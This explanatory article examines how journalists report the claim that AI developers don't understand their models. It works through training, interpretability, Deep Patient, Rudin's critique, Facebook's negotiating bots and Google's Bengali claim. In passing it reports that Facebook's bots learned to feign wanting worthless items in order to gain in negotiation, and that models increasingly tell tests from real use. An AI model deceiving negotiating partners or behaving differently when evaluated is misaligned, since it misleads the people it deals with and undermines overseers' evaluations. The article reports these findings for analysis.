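# "Even its creators don't understand it": how news coverage reports the limits of knowledge about AI models

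## What developers do and do not understand about their AI models

Since about 2016, journalists covering AI have regularly told readers that the people who build AI systems do not understand how those systems work. They describe the systems as mysteries, black boxes, or something their own makers cannot explain. We call all of these versions the "creators claim". Scientists and company executives make it too, and reporters often get it from them.

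The AI models in these stories are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers set by a training process rather than from rules written by hand. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on very large ones. The claim that even their creators don't understand them is partly true, and specialists say so. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), a survey by fourteen theorists, calls their field's understanding "primitive". But "understand" can mean at least five different things, and what developers know ranges from nearly everything to very little depending on which meaning a story uses.

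### How training sets the weights

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. The output is a single number, which goes on to other neurons. The weights and constants determine what the whole network does.

Developers choose how to arrange the neurons, what data to train on, what counts as a good answer and what rule will adjust the weights, but not the weights themselves. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains, researchers don't know how to pick good values in advance, so they start with random ones. Training then repeats two steps trillions of times: the model guesses the next word in a snippet of text, and a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right word slightly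 more likely.

A single training step is easy to follow in a network with one weight. Suppose the network multiplies its input by a weight, w, and should output 1 when the input is 1. If w starts at 0.2, the output is 0.2 and the squared error is 0.64. The slope of the error is −1.6, so the error falls as w rises. A typical rule subtracts a tenth of the slope from w, which gives 0.36. The next step gives 0.488, and further steps bring w closer to 1. In a large model, the algorithm adjusts billions of weights at once in this way, and the slope for each weight depends on the current values of the others.

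For a leading model, this first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In post-training, developers then train the model further on examples they have selected and reward the kinds of output they want. This gives them considerable influence over how the model behaves, but the training process still adjusts the weights automatically, so nobody sets them by hand at this stage either.

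Developers can print out any weight in their model, but no one decided what that weight was for. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, explains that the training examples specify what the last layer of neurons should produce, but not what the layers in between should do. This is why engineers call those layers "hidden". The learning algorithm has to find a use for them, and it provides no explanation of what that use is.

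### A network small enough to read

The same textbook chapter contains a network that a person can understand completely. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and two hidden neurons:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 − 2 × h2

The "max(0, …)" replaces any negative total with zero. Only four inputs are possible, so one can run them all.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | Output |
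|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on. The neuron h1 is the number of inputs that are on, and h2 is above zero only when both are on. The last line subtracts enough to cancel the count when both are on. Researchers would call h1 and h2 features, which are patterns of activity inside a network that stand for something a person can name. With all nine numbers visible, including two constants that are zero, a person can explain the whole network.

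Almost everything that makes this possible is missing from a real model. To begin with, the textbook uses weights chosen by hand. It warns that training would usually not find "clean, easily understood, integer-valued solutions" like these, and that the result of training depends on the random starting values. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024), which teaches with the same network, also points out that the example's weights are stipulated, whereas real networks learn theirs.

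More than one network can also produce the right answers. Suppose the two hidden neurons are instead max(0, x1 − x2) and max(0, x2 − x1), and the output is their sum. The output is again 0, 1, 1, 0 on the four inputs, but the explanation is different. Neither neuron holds a count, because one responds to "first without second" and the other to "second without first". An observer who saw only the outputs for those four inputs could not tell which network produced them. The networks can differ on other inputs. If both inputs are 0.5, the textbook's network outputs 1 and the alternative outputs 0.

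Developers cannot test a model on every possible input. A network with just 300 on-off inputs has about 2 × 10^90 possible input combinations, and a chatbot accepts whole documents. Reading the weights one by one does not help much either, because the largest language models have trillions of them and the meaning often does not sit in single weights. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) notes that many large networks form representations of abstract properties that do not map neatly onto individual numbers, and that the numbers interact in ways that make the path from input to output almost impossible to follow. A complete list of weights is a bit like a complete wiring diagram of an animal. *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (Henry, 2026), a blog post by an amateur researcher, points out that biologists have had such a diagram for a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s, and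 still argue about what it does and why.

### Five things "understand" can mean

Developers understand a model's code and training method in the way engineers ordinarily understand something they wrote. Simon and colleagues write that "nothing about the learning process is hidden," because the arrangement of neurons, the data, the objective and the adjustment rule are all explicit, and researchers can record every weight at every step. In their view, the difficulty is complexity. The training data are open to inspection but far too vast and varied for anyone to describe simply. Engineers also found most of the recipe by trial and error, so they often know that a step helps without knowing why. Even so, a story implying that developers do not know how they built the model would be wrong.

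Developers also know a good deal about a model's average performance. Researchers measure its loss, roughly how badly it predicts text it did not see in training, and within one family of designs the loss falls along a smooth curve as computing power, data and model size increase. The curve is a power law, so each increase by the same factor reduces the loss by the same proportion. If ten times the computing takes the loss from 4.0 to 3.6, the next tenfold increase should take it to about 3.24. Companies can use the curve to plan expensive training runs. Simon and colleagues write that "we still do not know" why the curve has this shape or what sets its steepness. Mathematicians have derived such laws for simpler systems, but *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, found that none of the rigorous analyses covers the transformer, the design used in today's language models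 and the one in which researchers first documented the laws.

Because loss is an average, developers also cannot tell from a lower loss whether the new model will be able to do long division or write a working program. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, lists among its open problems a theory that would predict when more data or a bigger network changes what a model can do.

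In March 2024, MIT Technology Review published a long feature on why training works so well at all. It remains one of the better examples in print of the claim that creators don't understand their models, because most of the piece sticks to one specific puzzle, generalization. A network trains on a limited set of examples and then does well on examples it has never seen.

The feature opens at OpenAI, where Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards were trying to teach a small language model to add. The model memorised the sums they showed it but failed on new ones. They left some runs going for days instead of hours by mistake, and came back to find the model had learned to add. The researchers named the effect grokking, and specialists quoted in the piece disagreed about its cause.

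The other main example is double descent. According to statistics textbooks, a model's errors on new data first fall and then rise as the model grows, because a model with enough adjustable numbers can fit every quirk of its training examples, like a wiggly line drawn through every dot on a chart. In 2018 Mikhail Belkin, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and his colleagues found cases where the errors fell, rose, and then fell again as the model got still bigger. Belkin suggested that a larger model has more possible curves, so it is more likely to end up with a smooth one, and smooth curves tend to work better on new data. He thought this explained the basics, until large language models arrived. "It was like, okay, we understand nothing at all," he told the magazine.

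Alicia Curth, a statistician at Cambridge, disagreed in the same article. Her team argued that double descent is an illusion caused by using the number of weights to measure a model's complexity. Adding weights sometimes makes a model more complex and sometimes less, they said, and with a better measure, large models may fit classical statistics. Curth accepted that much about big models remains unexplained but held that the mathematics needed to explain it already exists. So the experts disagreed about how much is unexplained as well as how to explain it. Although Belkin said in the article, "Obviously, we're not completely ignorant," its summary was that "nobody knows exactly how—or why—it works." That summary is less precise than the article's evidence because it combines the "how," which developers wrote themselves, with the "why," which Belkin and Curth were debating.

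Two years later, theorists have made some progress. One of the clearer cases in the survey by Simon and colleagues is about how sharply the error curves around the current weights. In a simplified form of training, where every step uses the whole dataset instead of the small random batches developers normally use, this curvature rises to about 2 divided by the step size and then stays near that value. Part of the reason is that when the steps are too big for the curve, each one overshoots the bottom by more than the last. In the one-weight example above, a step size of 1.1 instead of 0.1 sends w from 0.2 to 1.96 to −0.152, further from 1 each time. Researchers can now explain quantitatively why this form of training stays near the threshold instead of diverging, but they can't yet explain why the curvature rises in realistic networks. Simon and colleagues expect a proper theory to develop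 from results like this one, though they also think the mysteries are arguably deeper than a decade or two ago because the models have changed so much.

When most readers hear that nobody understands AI, they probably take it to mean that nobody can explain how a chatbot arrived at a particular answer. For complicated answers, the claim that even a model's creators don't understand it is close to true. Developers can record the output of every neuron as the model produces its reply, but in the words of Quanta Magazine, "all these numbers don't add up to an explanation". Researchers in the field of interpretability are trying to find one, and they have identified procedures that models use for some small tasks, such as simple arithmetic or finding a relevant word earlier in a sentence. The interpretability gap, the distance between what a model can do and what researchers can explain about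 how it does it, is still wide.

Finally, developers know something about how a model will behave in situations nobody has tried, because they can test it on thousands of cases and work out how often it fails. But those results may not carry over to new cases, which is how the two small networks came to differ at 0.5. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which good results before release often overstate how useful a system will be in practice. Abilities are also uneven, so success on a hard task does not guarantee success on an easier one. They also report that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which makes tests a less reliable guide to how models behave in use. Computer Weekly, covering their report, quoted its statement that how and why models acquire abilities and behave as they do is "often difficult to predict, even for developers". This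 is narrower than the claim that creators don't understand their models, because it concerns prediction and is qualified by "often".

### Opacity, secrecy and technical training

Opacity is the difficulty of saying why a system gave a particular output, even with full access to its weights. People also use the word more loosely. In *How the Machine "Thinks"*, Jenna Burrell (2016) distinguishes three reasons an algorithm may be opaque: a company or government may keep it secret, the person looking at it may lack the training to read code, or the way machine learning works at scale may make it hard for anyone to interpret.

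Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan on the advice of a neural network and keeps the model secret. Publishing the model would end the secrecy, but the applicant still could not make sense of the file, though a programming course or an expert could help. Even the bank's own engineer, who has the file and the training, may be unable to say what about the application led the network to its score. Only the engineer's problem supports the claim that even a model's creators don't understand it. When a company declines to say what data it trained a model on, it is withholding something its staff know.

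Zednik follows the philosopher Paul Humphreys in treating opacity as relative to a person. A system is opaque to someone who lacks the knowledge needed to explain it. An engineer may want to know which internal representation to fix, while a regulator wants to know whether the network breaks discrimination law. An explanation that satisfies one may be useless to the other, so the claim that "nobody understands it" can be false for one purpose and true for another.

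The term "black box" describes any system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose workings are hidden or not understood. At a university event in November 2026, the physicist Barak Shoshany asked the audience who fully understands modern AI, then showed a slide with the answer that AIs are black boxes and no one does. Henry, who was in the room, agreed that no one fully understands modern AI but objected to calling AIs black boxes. A customer who can only send text to a chatbot and read its replies can't see its workings, while someone who holds the weights can look inside but can't yet fully understand what they see. A reader who hears only "black box" can't tell which of these situations the speaker means.

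### From "not explained" to "out of control"

A news story has an uncertainty frame when its main point is what experts do not know. Communication researchers usually follow Robert Entman in defining framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more salient, in a way that promotes a particular reading of the problem. An ordinary story about a new chatbot might mention near the end that its workings are poorly understood, while a story with an uncertainty frame would put that in the headline.

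Experts can be uncertain in different ways. In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, Gustafson and Rice (2020) distinguish gaps in knowledge, disagreement among experts, measured error (such as a range or a probability), and the standing possibility that later science will overturn what everyone now believes. The first three can all apply to one AI model. No one can trace why it gave a certain answer, which is a gap in knowledge. Belkin and Curth disagree about double descent. A finding that the model answers between 4 and 6 per cent of a given type of question wrongly would be measured error. The claim that even a model's creators don't understand it describes a gap. Developers may well know the same model's error rate, and a story that mentions only the gap leaves out a number that could have helped readers judge how much the gap matters for their intended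 use. Audiences also respond differently to different kinds of uncertainty.

Readers who are told that even a model's creators don't understand it, without details of what the creators do and do not understand, may conclude more than the reporter claimed. They may infer that the system is unknowable because experts have not explained it, and then that it is out of control because it is unknowable. Each inference needs a premise that the original claim does not contain.

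Calling something unknowable, rather than just unexplained, requires a reason to think that nobody could find the explanation, and the fact that nobody has found it yet is not enough. Humphreys uses a separate term, essential opacity, for systems that a given person cannot come to know. As Zednik notes, even this is a practical limit that depends on time, money and computing power, so better methods can shrink it. Some systems may stay opaque regardless, but researchers do explain some things that were once unexplained. The hovering curvature was reported as a regularity in 2021, and by 2022 other researchers had worked out a quantitative account of what keeps it there.

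The inference from "unknowable" to "out of control" relies on a separate assumption, that people can direct, limit, correct or stop a system only if they can explain it. The 2024 MIT Technology Review feature partly supports this assumption, calling an explanation "a crucial step towards controlling more powerful future models", and Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then working at OpenAI, compared a powerful model without guarantees to a very fast car with a shaky steering wheel. Both were talking about what future systems might require, which is a narrower claim than that nobody can control today's systems. Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, dispute a similar inference, that people who cannot see inside an algorithm must be politically powerless before it. Their counterexample is the gig workers who devise tactics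 for gaming surge prices on ride-sharing apps without having seen Uber's algorithm.

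## "The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI": MIT Technology Review, 2017

In April 2017 MIT Technology Review ran a cover story by Will Knight, its senior editor for AI, titled *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI*, with the subtitle "No one really knows how the most advanced algorithms do what they do." The article also appeared under other headlines, so a reader's idea of what Knight had claimed would have depended a good deal on where they found it. It circulated as "There's a big problem with AI: even its creators can't explain how it works", and the technology forum Slashdot posted it with nearly the same wording, as *A Big Problem With AI*. The blog Boing Boing chose a milder headline, *AI has a legibility problem* (2017). In Japan, the magazine's collection *AI and bias* (2018) gave the piece a title about humanity still having the option not to trust AI, or not to use it.

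Knight began with an experimental car that the chip maker Nvidia had tested on roads in New Jersey. It learned to drive by watching a human do it, and Knight wrote that even its engineers "may struggle to isolate the reason for any single action". Nvidia's network, PilotNet, was small by today's standards, with 250,000 weights according to *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019). Nvidia's researchers were already working on the problem. In the month Knight's article came out, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, described a way to find which parts of the road image most influenced the steering. These included lane markings, road edges, other cars and roadside bushes. MIT Technology Review covered the method in a follow-up, which the website GotchaMobi reposted as *Nvidia makes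 a self-driving AI that tells you how it works*. The follow-up was more careful than that headline, calling the method a good start but not "a complete explanation".

### Deep Patient

Knight's most striking example was Deep Patient, a system that researchers at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York built to predict disease from hospital records. Knight called it "incredibly good" at this. It seemed to anticipate schizophrenia, which doctors find very hard to predict, but Joel Dudley, who led the team, did not know how it did so. "We can build these models," Dudley told him, "but we don't know how they work."

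*Deep Patient* (Miotto, Li and colleagues, 2016), which Dudley and his team had published a year earlier, describes the system more fully. It consisted of two programs, and the output of the first was the input to the second. The first was a neural network that compressed each patient's record from 41,072 entries, covering diagnoses, drugs, procedures, lab tests and the topics of doctors' notes, to 500 numbers. To train the network, the team blanked out random parts of the data and adjusted the weights until the network could fill the gaps. They used records from about 700,000 patients and did not tell the network which diseases they wanted to predict.

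The second program made the predictions. For each disease, the team used another 200,000 patients to train a "random forest", which combines the predictions of 100 decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no checks to the 500 numbers. The team then tested the whole system on 76,214 patients left out of the training data, using their records up to the end of 2013 to predict which of 78 diseases doctors would newly diagnose in 2014.

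The compression step made the system hard to explain. A random forest working on the original records tests named items, such as whether a patient took a certain drug. In Deep Patient, it tested whether, say, number 212 was above some value, and nobody knew what number 212 stood for.

The team ran the same test with the original records, and with an older compression method called principal component analysis:

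| | Original records | Principal component analysis | Deep Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking score, average | 0.659 | 0.696 | 0.773 |
| Ranking score, schizophrenia | 0.791 | 0.788 | 0.853 |
| Accuracy | 0.805 | 0.879 | 0.929 |
| F-score | 0.084 | 0.104 | 0.181 |

The ranking score is the chance that the system gives a higher risk to a patient who went on to get the diagnosis than to one who did not. Guessing would score 0.5. Deep Patient was clearly better than the alternatives, but "incredibly good" is generous. A later review, *Opportunities and obstacles for deep learning in biology and medicine*, described it as having "over 90% accuracy". That is true but not very informative, because if 2 per cent of patients develop a disease, a program that always answers "no" is 98 per cent accurate. The F-score avoids this problem by combining the share of warnings that were right with the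 share of cases the system caught. A score of 0.181 means that, on average, most of the warnings were false, the system missed most of the cases, or both.

The table also makes the schizophrenia result look less mysterious. Predictions from the original records, without any neural network, had a ranking score of 0.791, about four-fifths of the way from guessing to Deep Patient's score. So most of Dudley's puzzle was about what hospital records contain. Perhaps they show signs of a suspected illness, such as a referral or a prescription, before anyone enters the formal diagnosis. This is a guess, but a researcher could check it without understanding the network.

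Miotto and colleagues could even explain some of the system's failures. It did badly on high blood pressure and uncomplicated diabetes, they thought, because doctors screen for both with routine lab tests, and the data recorded how often a patient had a test but not the result. They could not explain what the 500 numbers meant or which rules led to the better predictions. They called the learned features "not easily interpretable", proposed adding a tool to show clinicians what drove each prediction, and left the search for the rules to future work. Dudley's "we don't know how they work" fairly summarizes that gap, but a reader who saw only that quotation would not learn how much the team did know.

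### What Knight said about opening the box

In the article, Knight wrote that engineers "cannot fully explain" the behaviour of their apps. The headline about creators left out "fully". He mainly wanted to know why a system made a particular decision, because it would otherwise be hard to predict when it might fail. That concern is narrower than either headline suggests.

Knight did make one sweeping claim of his own: "We've never before built machines that operate in ways their creators don't understand." Two magazine features from the year before contain counterexamples. Davide Castelvecchi wrote one for Nature, and Scientific American reprinted it as *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* It opens in 1991 with Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student who had trained a neural network to steer a Humvee. As the vehicle approached a bridge, it swerved, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel. He found out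 why only after testing the network's responses to many images. It had been using the grass beside the road as its guide, and the view changed at the bridge.

Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* (2016), by the neuroscientist Aaron Bornstein, describes the other counterexample. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of Sussex University had software design a circuit that could tell two audio tones apart. Some of the circuit's components were not connected to the rest, yet it stopped working without them. Thompson took it apart and discovered that it relied on slight electromagnetic interference between neighbouring parts. Pomerleau and Thompson had both built something they did not understand, and both later worked out the part that had puzzled them. Their cases show that a creator's inability to explain a system can be temporary, though their systems were far smaller than a modern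 network and the same methods might not work today.

Knight also described several attempts to see inside newer networks. Google's Deep Dream project ran an image-recognition network roughly in reverse to produce pictures of what it had learned to recognise. Its pictures of dumbbells included a human arm, from which the researchers concluded that the network had learned the arm as part of the object. Jason Yosinski had built a tool that searches for the image that most strongly activates any chosen neuron. At MIT, Regina Barzilay and her colleagues had adapted a system that reads pathology reports so that it highlighted the phrases representing the pattern it had found. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had just chosen to fund 13 projects on explainable AI. Knight warned that explanations of this kind always simplify and may leave out something vital, and Carlos Guestrin, who had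 developed one of the methods, told him that "truly interpretable AI" was a long way off.

The article is inconsistent about whether the opacity was permanent. Knight wrote that Deep Dream proved deep learning "need not be entirely inscrutable". He also wrote that future techniques would not all be "equally unknowable", which implies that the current ones were. He quoted Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of Wyoming, who suggested that part of intelligence might be "just instinctual, or subconscious, or inscrutable". Knight concluded that, if so, people might have to trust AI's judgement or do without it.

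But Clune was talking about whether an AI could fully explain itself, as we might ask a person to, which is a separate question from whether researchers could work out what it is doing. People can't say how they recognise a face, but neuroscientists have found a region of the brain that responds to faces. Knight blurred the two questions from the start, complaining both that engineers might not find the cause of the car's mistake and that "you can't ask it". The designer's blog Big Medium later summed up his subject, in *the dark secret at the heart of ai*, as "the unknowable logic of our most sophisticated algorithms".

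In Nautilus, Bornstein gave a more useful answer to the question in his article's title, whether AI is permanently inscrutable. Some researchers he interviewed hoped for a few general laws, like Newton's. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci thought that understanding, if it came, might look more like evolutionary biology, with many partial explanations that each hold in their own context. On that view, researchers could keep learning a great deal about a network without finding a single neat explanation for it.

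### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thought much of this effort was misdirected. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which Nature Machine Intelligence published in 2019, she argued that courts, hospitals and lenders should instead use models simple enough for people to understand.

Rudin also argued that explanations of a black box are unreliable. An explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If it matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original, so it must be wrong somewhere, and the user can't tell where. Highlighting the parts of an image that influence a network's output has a different weakness, because it doesn't show how the network uses them. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a husky, the highlighted evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost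 the same as the highlighted evidence for "transverse flute". The same criticism applies to Nvidia's method, which can show an engineer that lane markings influence the steering but not how the network turns them into a steering angle.

She also denied that people must give up accuracy to get a readable model. Bornstein had reported such a trade-off, illustrated with a DARPA chart that put deep learning at the accurate but obscure end. Rudin pointed out that a similar chart in DARPA's call for proposals had no units on its axes and was not based on data. Her best-known counterexample involves COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but three rules did as well on data from one Florida county. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or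 three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

This is a strong argument against COMPAS but a weak one against neural networks, because COMPAS isn't a neural network. Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could read the model if the company published it, so the obstacle is secrecy. Her evidence from credit scoring is more relevant. In a 2018 competition, the organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but readable models performed just as well on the same data. She suspects this is common, because a limited set of data usually allows many models of similar accuracy, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple.

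A case reported in Nautilus shows why a readable model can be useful even when it is less accurate. A team in Pittsburgh wanted to predict which pneumonia patients could safely go home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but the team had also trained a model that produced written rules, and one rule was to send home patients with asthma. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so the hospital sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did so well that they looked low-risk in the data. The neural networks had presumably learned the same pattern. The team could not have detected this from the networks' accuracy, because it measured accuracy on records from the same hospital.

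Deep Patient is a harder case for Rudin. She expects simple models to compete on data like hospital records, yet the compressed version of the records did much better than the originals. But Miotto and colleagues did not compare it with readable models that specialists had carefully built for each disease, so their results don't settle whether simple models can compete here.

The main reply to Rudin concerns images and language. Researchers in Castelvecchi's feature said that transparent methods can work well when someone has already described a problem as a set of facts, but are worse at extracting those facts from raw data. A judge can make sense of a rule about "more than three earlier offences" but not one about the brightness of a single pixel. Rudin accepted that vision was harder and offered a partial answer, a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with typical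 examples, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. But the comparison happens in an extra layer at the end, so a person can see which parts matched without knowing how the earlier layers led to the match. She had no equivalent for language, and nobody has since built a model that writes as well as a neural network and is as easy to read as her three rules.

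This matters more now than it did in 2017. The car Knight described and Deep Patient each did one task, so their makers could at least look for a simpler model to do it. *Inner workings of AI an enigma* (Agence France-Presse, 2025) covers chatbots, which attempt almost any task a user can put into words, and by then there was no readable model to use instead.

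## Facebook's bots and Google's Bengali claim: mysteries with ordinary explanations

Deep Patient's makers could not say what its 500 numbers meant. In two other well-known stories, researchers had already published an explanation for the supposed mystery. In July 2017, news outlets reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots after they invented a secret language. In April 2023, the CBS programme 60 Minutes reported that a Google AI had taught itself Bengali.

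People may say that nobody knows why an AI system did something in three different cases. Researchers may not yet be able to explain it. Specialists may know the cause even though the speaker doesn't. Or the answer may be in a paper or dataset that the people telling the story didn't check. Only the first case supports the claim that even a model's creators don't understand it.

### How Facebook's bots learned to bargain

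In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, mostly from Facebook's AI research lab, set out to build a chatbot that could negotiate with people. In their game, two players see the same five to seven items (books, hats and balls) and have to agree on who gets what. The items are worth 10 points in total to each player, but each has private values for them, so a ball might be worth 3 points to one player and nothing to the other. If they can't agree, both get zero.

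The team first collected 5,808 negotiations between pairs of people and trained a neural network to imitate them. The resulting bot wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. Against people, it averaged 4.7 points to their 5.8.

The researchers then had the bot practise against another bot, using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. After each negotiation, the algorithm compared the bot's score with its running average. If the score was higher, the algorithm adjusted the weights to make the words the bot had used more likely, and if it was lower, less likely. The last word was credited with the full difference between the score and the average, and each earlier word got 5 per cent less credit than the word after it. If the bot scored 8 and its average was 6, its last word got a credit of 2, and a word ten places earlier got about 1.2.

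This calculation didn't include the quality of the English, so a garbled sentence that led to a good deal scored as well as a grammatical one. A partner trained only on human conversations could still keep the bot using English, because it would probably misread garbled messages and the bot would get a worse deal. But when the researchers let both bots keep learning, each could adapt to the other's odd phrasing, and they drifted away from English. One of them, called Alice, produced lines such as "balls have zero to me to me to me to me".

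The repetition may have carried information. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, suggested that a bot might say "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item, though he wasn't translating Alice's messages. Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, told the fact-checking site Snopes that the bots had, in a sense, "a simple language" that was hard for people to understand. So a reporter could fairly have written that the researchers knew why the bots' English had drifted but may not have known what every message meant.

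To fix the problem, the team stopped updating the partner's weights and added one round of imitating people after every four rounds of reinforcement learning. This left only a little drift. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model chooses between when predicting what a person will write next, rose from 5.47 before this training to 5.86 after it. The resulting bots could bargain with people in English, and few people seemed to notice they were talking to a machine.

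The paper also reported that some bots pretended to want an item that was worthless to them, so that they could "compromise" later by giving it up. Nobody had programmed them to do this, but the reward again probably explains it, since the trick could win them a better deal.

### How a change to the training became an emergency

Facebook disclosed this itself in its June 2017 announcement, writing that the bots had "developed their own language for negotiating" and describing how the team had prevented it. Early coverage was calm. Despite its dramatic headline, the World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* (2017) explained that the researchers "needed to tweak their model".

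In mid-July the magazine Fast Co. Design printed part of the garbled conversation and Batra's explanation that "there was no reward to sticking to English language". Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand* repeated both the explanation and the magazine's more ominous line, "Then they stopped it." The day after the magazine's story came out, Elon Musk told a meeting of US governors that AI threatened human civilization. Snopes thought it was probably no coincidence that both stories spread widely that month.

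By the end of July, news outlets were reporting the change to the training as a shutdown. The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) said the bots' version of English "remained mysterious to the humans that supposedly look after them", though it quoted Batra's explanation further down. Quartz collected more alarming examples, including BGR's headline "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language". The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) noted that the Sun had asked "Are machines taking over?" and that Seven News in Australia had called the episode an "artificial intelligence emergency". According to Gizmodo, a British tabloid found a robotics professor to warn that similar technology "could be lethal" in military robots. The BBC looked into the British stories,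 and The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017) traced them all to Facebook's June blog post.

"There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down," Lewis told Snopes. The team had stopped some experiments because the bots weren't using English as people do, then changed the training. If that counted as shutting down AI, he said, researchers did it every time they stopped a job on a computer. The Independent amended its article to stress that the researchers had not been afraid, but kept "shut down" in the headline and "mysterious" in the text.

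The story kept circulating after it was corrected. Misbar's *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic* (2021) rebutted it again four years later. In February 2026, Moltbook, a website where AI agents post messages to each other, caused a similar stir, and Kahn's *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (2026) covered the resemblance in Fortune.

Researchers already knew why the bots' language drifted. Other groups had published work on bots that invent simple languages, and Lewis called the effect "not important or particularly surprising". Reporters could have found the cause in Facebook's own post, and those who quoted Batra already had the explanation.

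### "Which it was not trained to know"

The 60 Minutes report was harder to doubt because senior people at Google took part in it. CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* gives the text of the broadcast. The correspondent, Scott Pelley, called "emergent properties", skills that AI systems develop unexpectedly, the "most mysterious" of the issues he had discussed. His example was a Google program that had "adapted, on its own" after someone prompted it in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, then said that after very little prompting in Bengali, "it can now translate all of Bengali".

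The programme cut to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, who said that people in the field call an aspect of this a "black box". "You can't quite tell why it said this, or why it got wrong," he said, but he added that researchers had some ideas and were getting better at it. Pelley asked how Google could have "turned it loose on society" without fully understanding it. Pichai replied, "I don't think we fully understand how a human mind works either."

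Pichai's description of the black box was reasonable, but the broadcast put it straight after the Bengali example without showing what question he was answering. Viewers would naturally have taken it as a comment on how the program had learned Bengali. Pelley's question to him was fair, though the Bengali example was a poor reason for asking it. Pichai's reply about the human mind was weak, because our ignorance about brains has no bearing on whether a chatbot is ready for release.

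The program was PaLM, the language model that Google had built into its chatbot Bard, and its training data included Bengali. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, pointed this out on Twitter. BuzzFeed News reported that she cited Google's paper on PaLM, which put Bengali's share of the training data at 0.026 per cent.

That is a small share, but PaLM's training data came to 780 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The Daily Beast put the Bengali part at roughly 194 million tokens. Even if each Bengali word took five tokens, that would be nearly 39 million words, or almost 400 books of 100,000 words each. Mitchell largely explained the mystery in a tweet, writing that a model trained on Bengali will "quite easily slide into what it knows" when someone prompts it in Bengali.

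Google replied that it had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. Its spokesperson, Jason Post, told BuzzFeed News that PaLM had learned to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but that Google had not trained it to translate or answer questions. This claim was more defensible than the one on television, which treated it as surprising that the program knew Bengali at all. CBS did not respond on the record to BuzzFeed News, though a spokesperson told The Daily Beast that the program was PaLM, not Bard. A copy of CBS's text from May 2024 still includes the "not trained to know" line, with no correction.

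Some outlets then reported the error as an admission by Google. Rev's *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript* labels the line about training as narration, so the words were the programme's own. But Futurism wrote that Manyika had "admitted" that the AI had somehow learned a language on which Google had not trained it. Asia News Network's *Google's AI apparently learned Bangla without any training* (2023), from Dhaka, also credited the claim to Manyika, although the next line on the page corrected the headline.

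### What the training data contained

Google had made a bolder claim a year earlier, when Pichai said at its 2022 developer conference that PaLM "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English". Parallel sentences are the same sentence in two languages, and translation software is usually trained on them. If he was right, PaLM had learned to translate Bengali without seeing a single translated example.

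He was wrong about that too. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023), published the month after the broadcast, describes a search of PaLM's training data. The three researchers, two of whom worked at Google, found 826,933 passages entirely in Bengali and another 64,012 that mixed Bengali and English. Of the mixed passages, 16,138 contained at least one sentence with its translation, and there were 43,046 translated pairs in total. The researchers counted them with software, which they warned could make mistakes, especially in languages with less text online. Even if most of the 43,046 pairs were mistakes, "never" would still be false.

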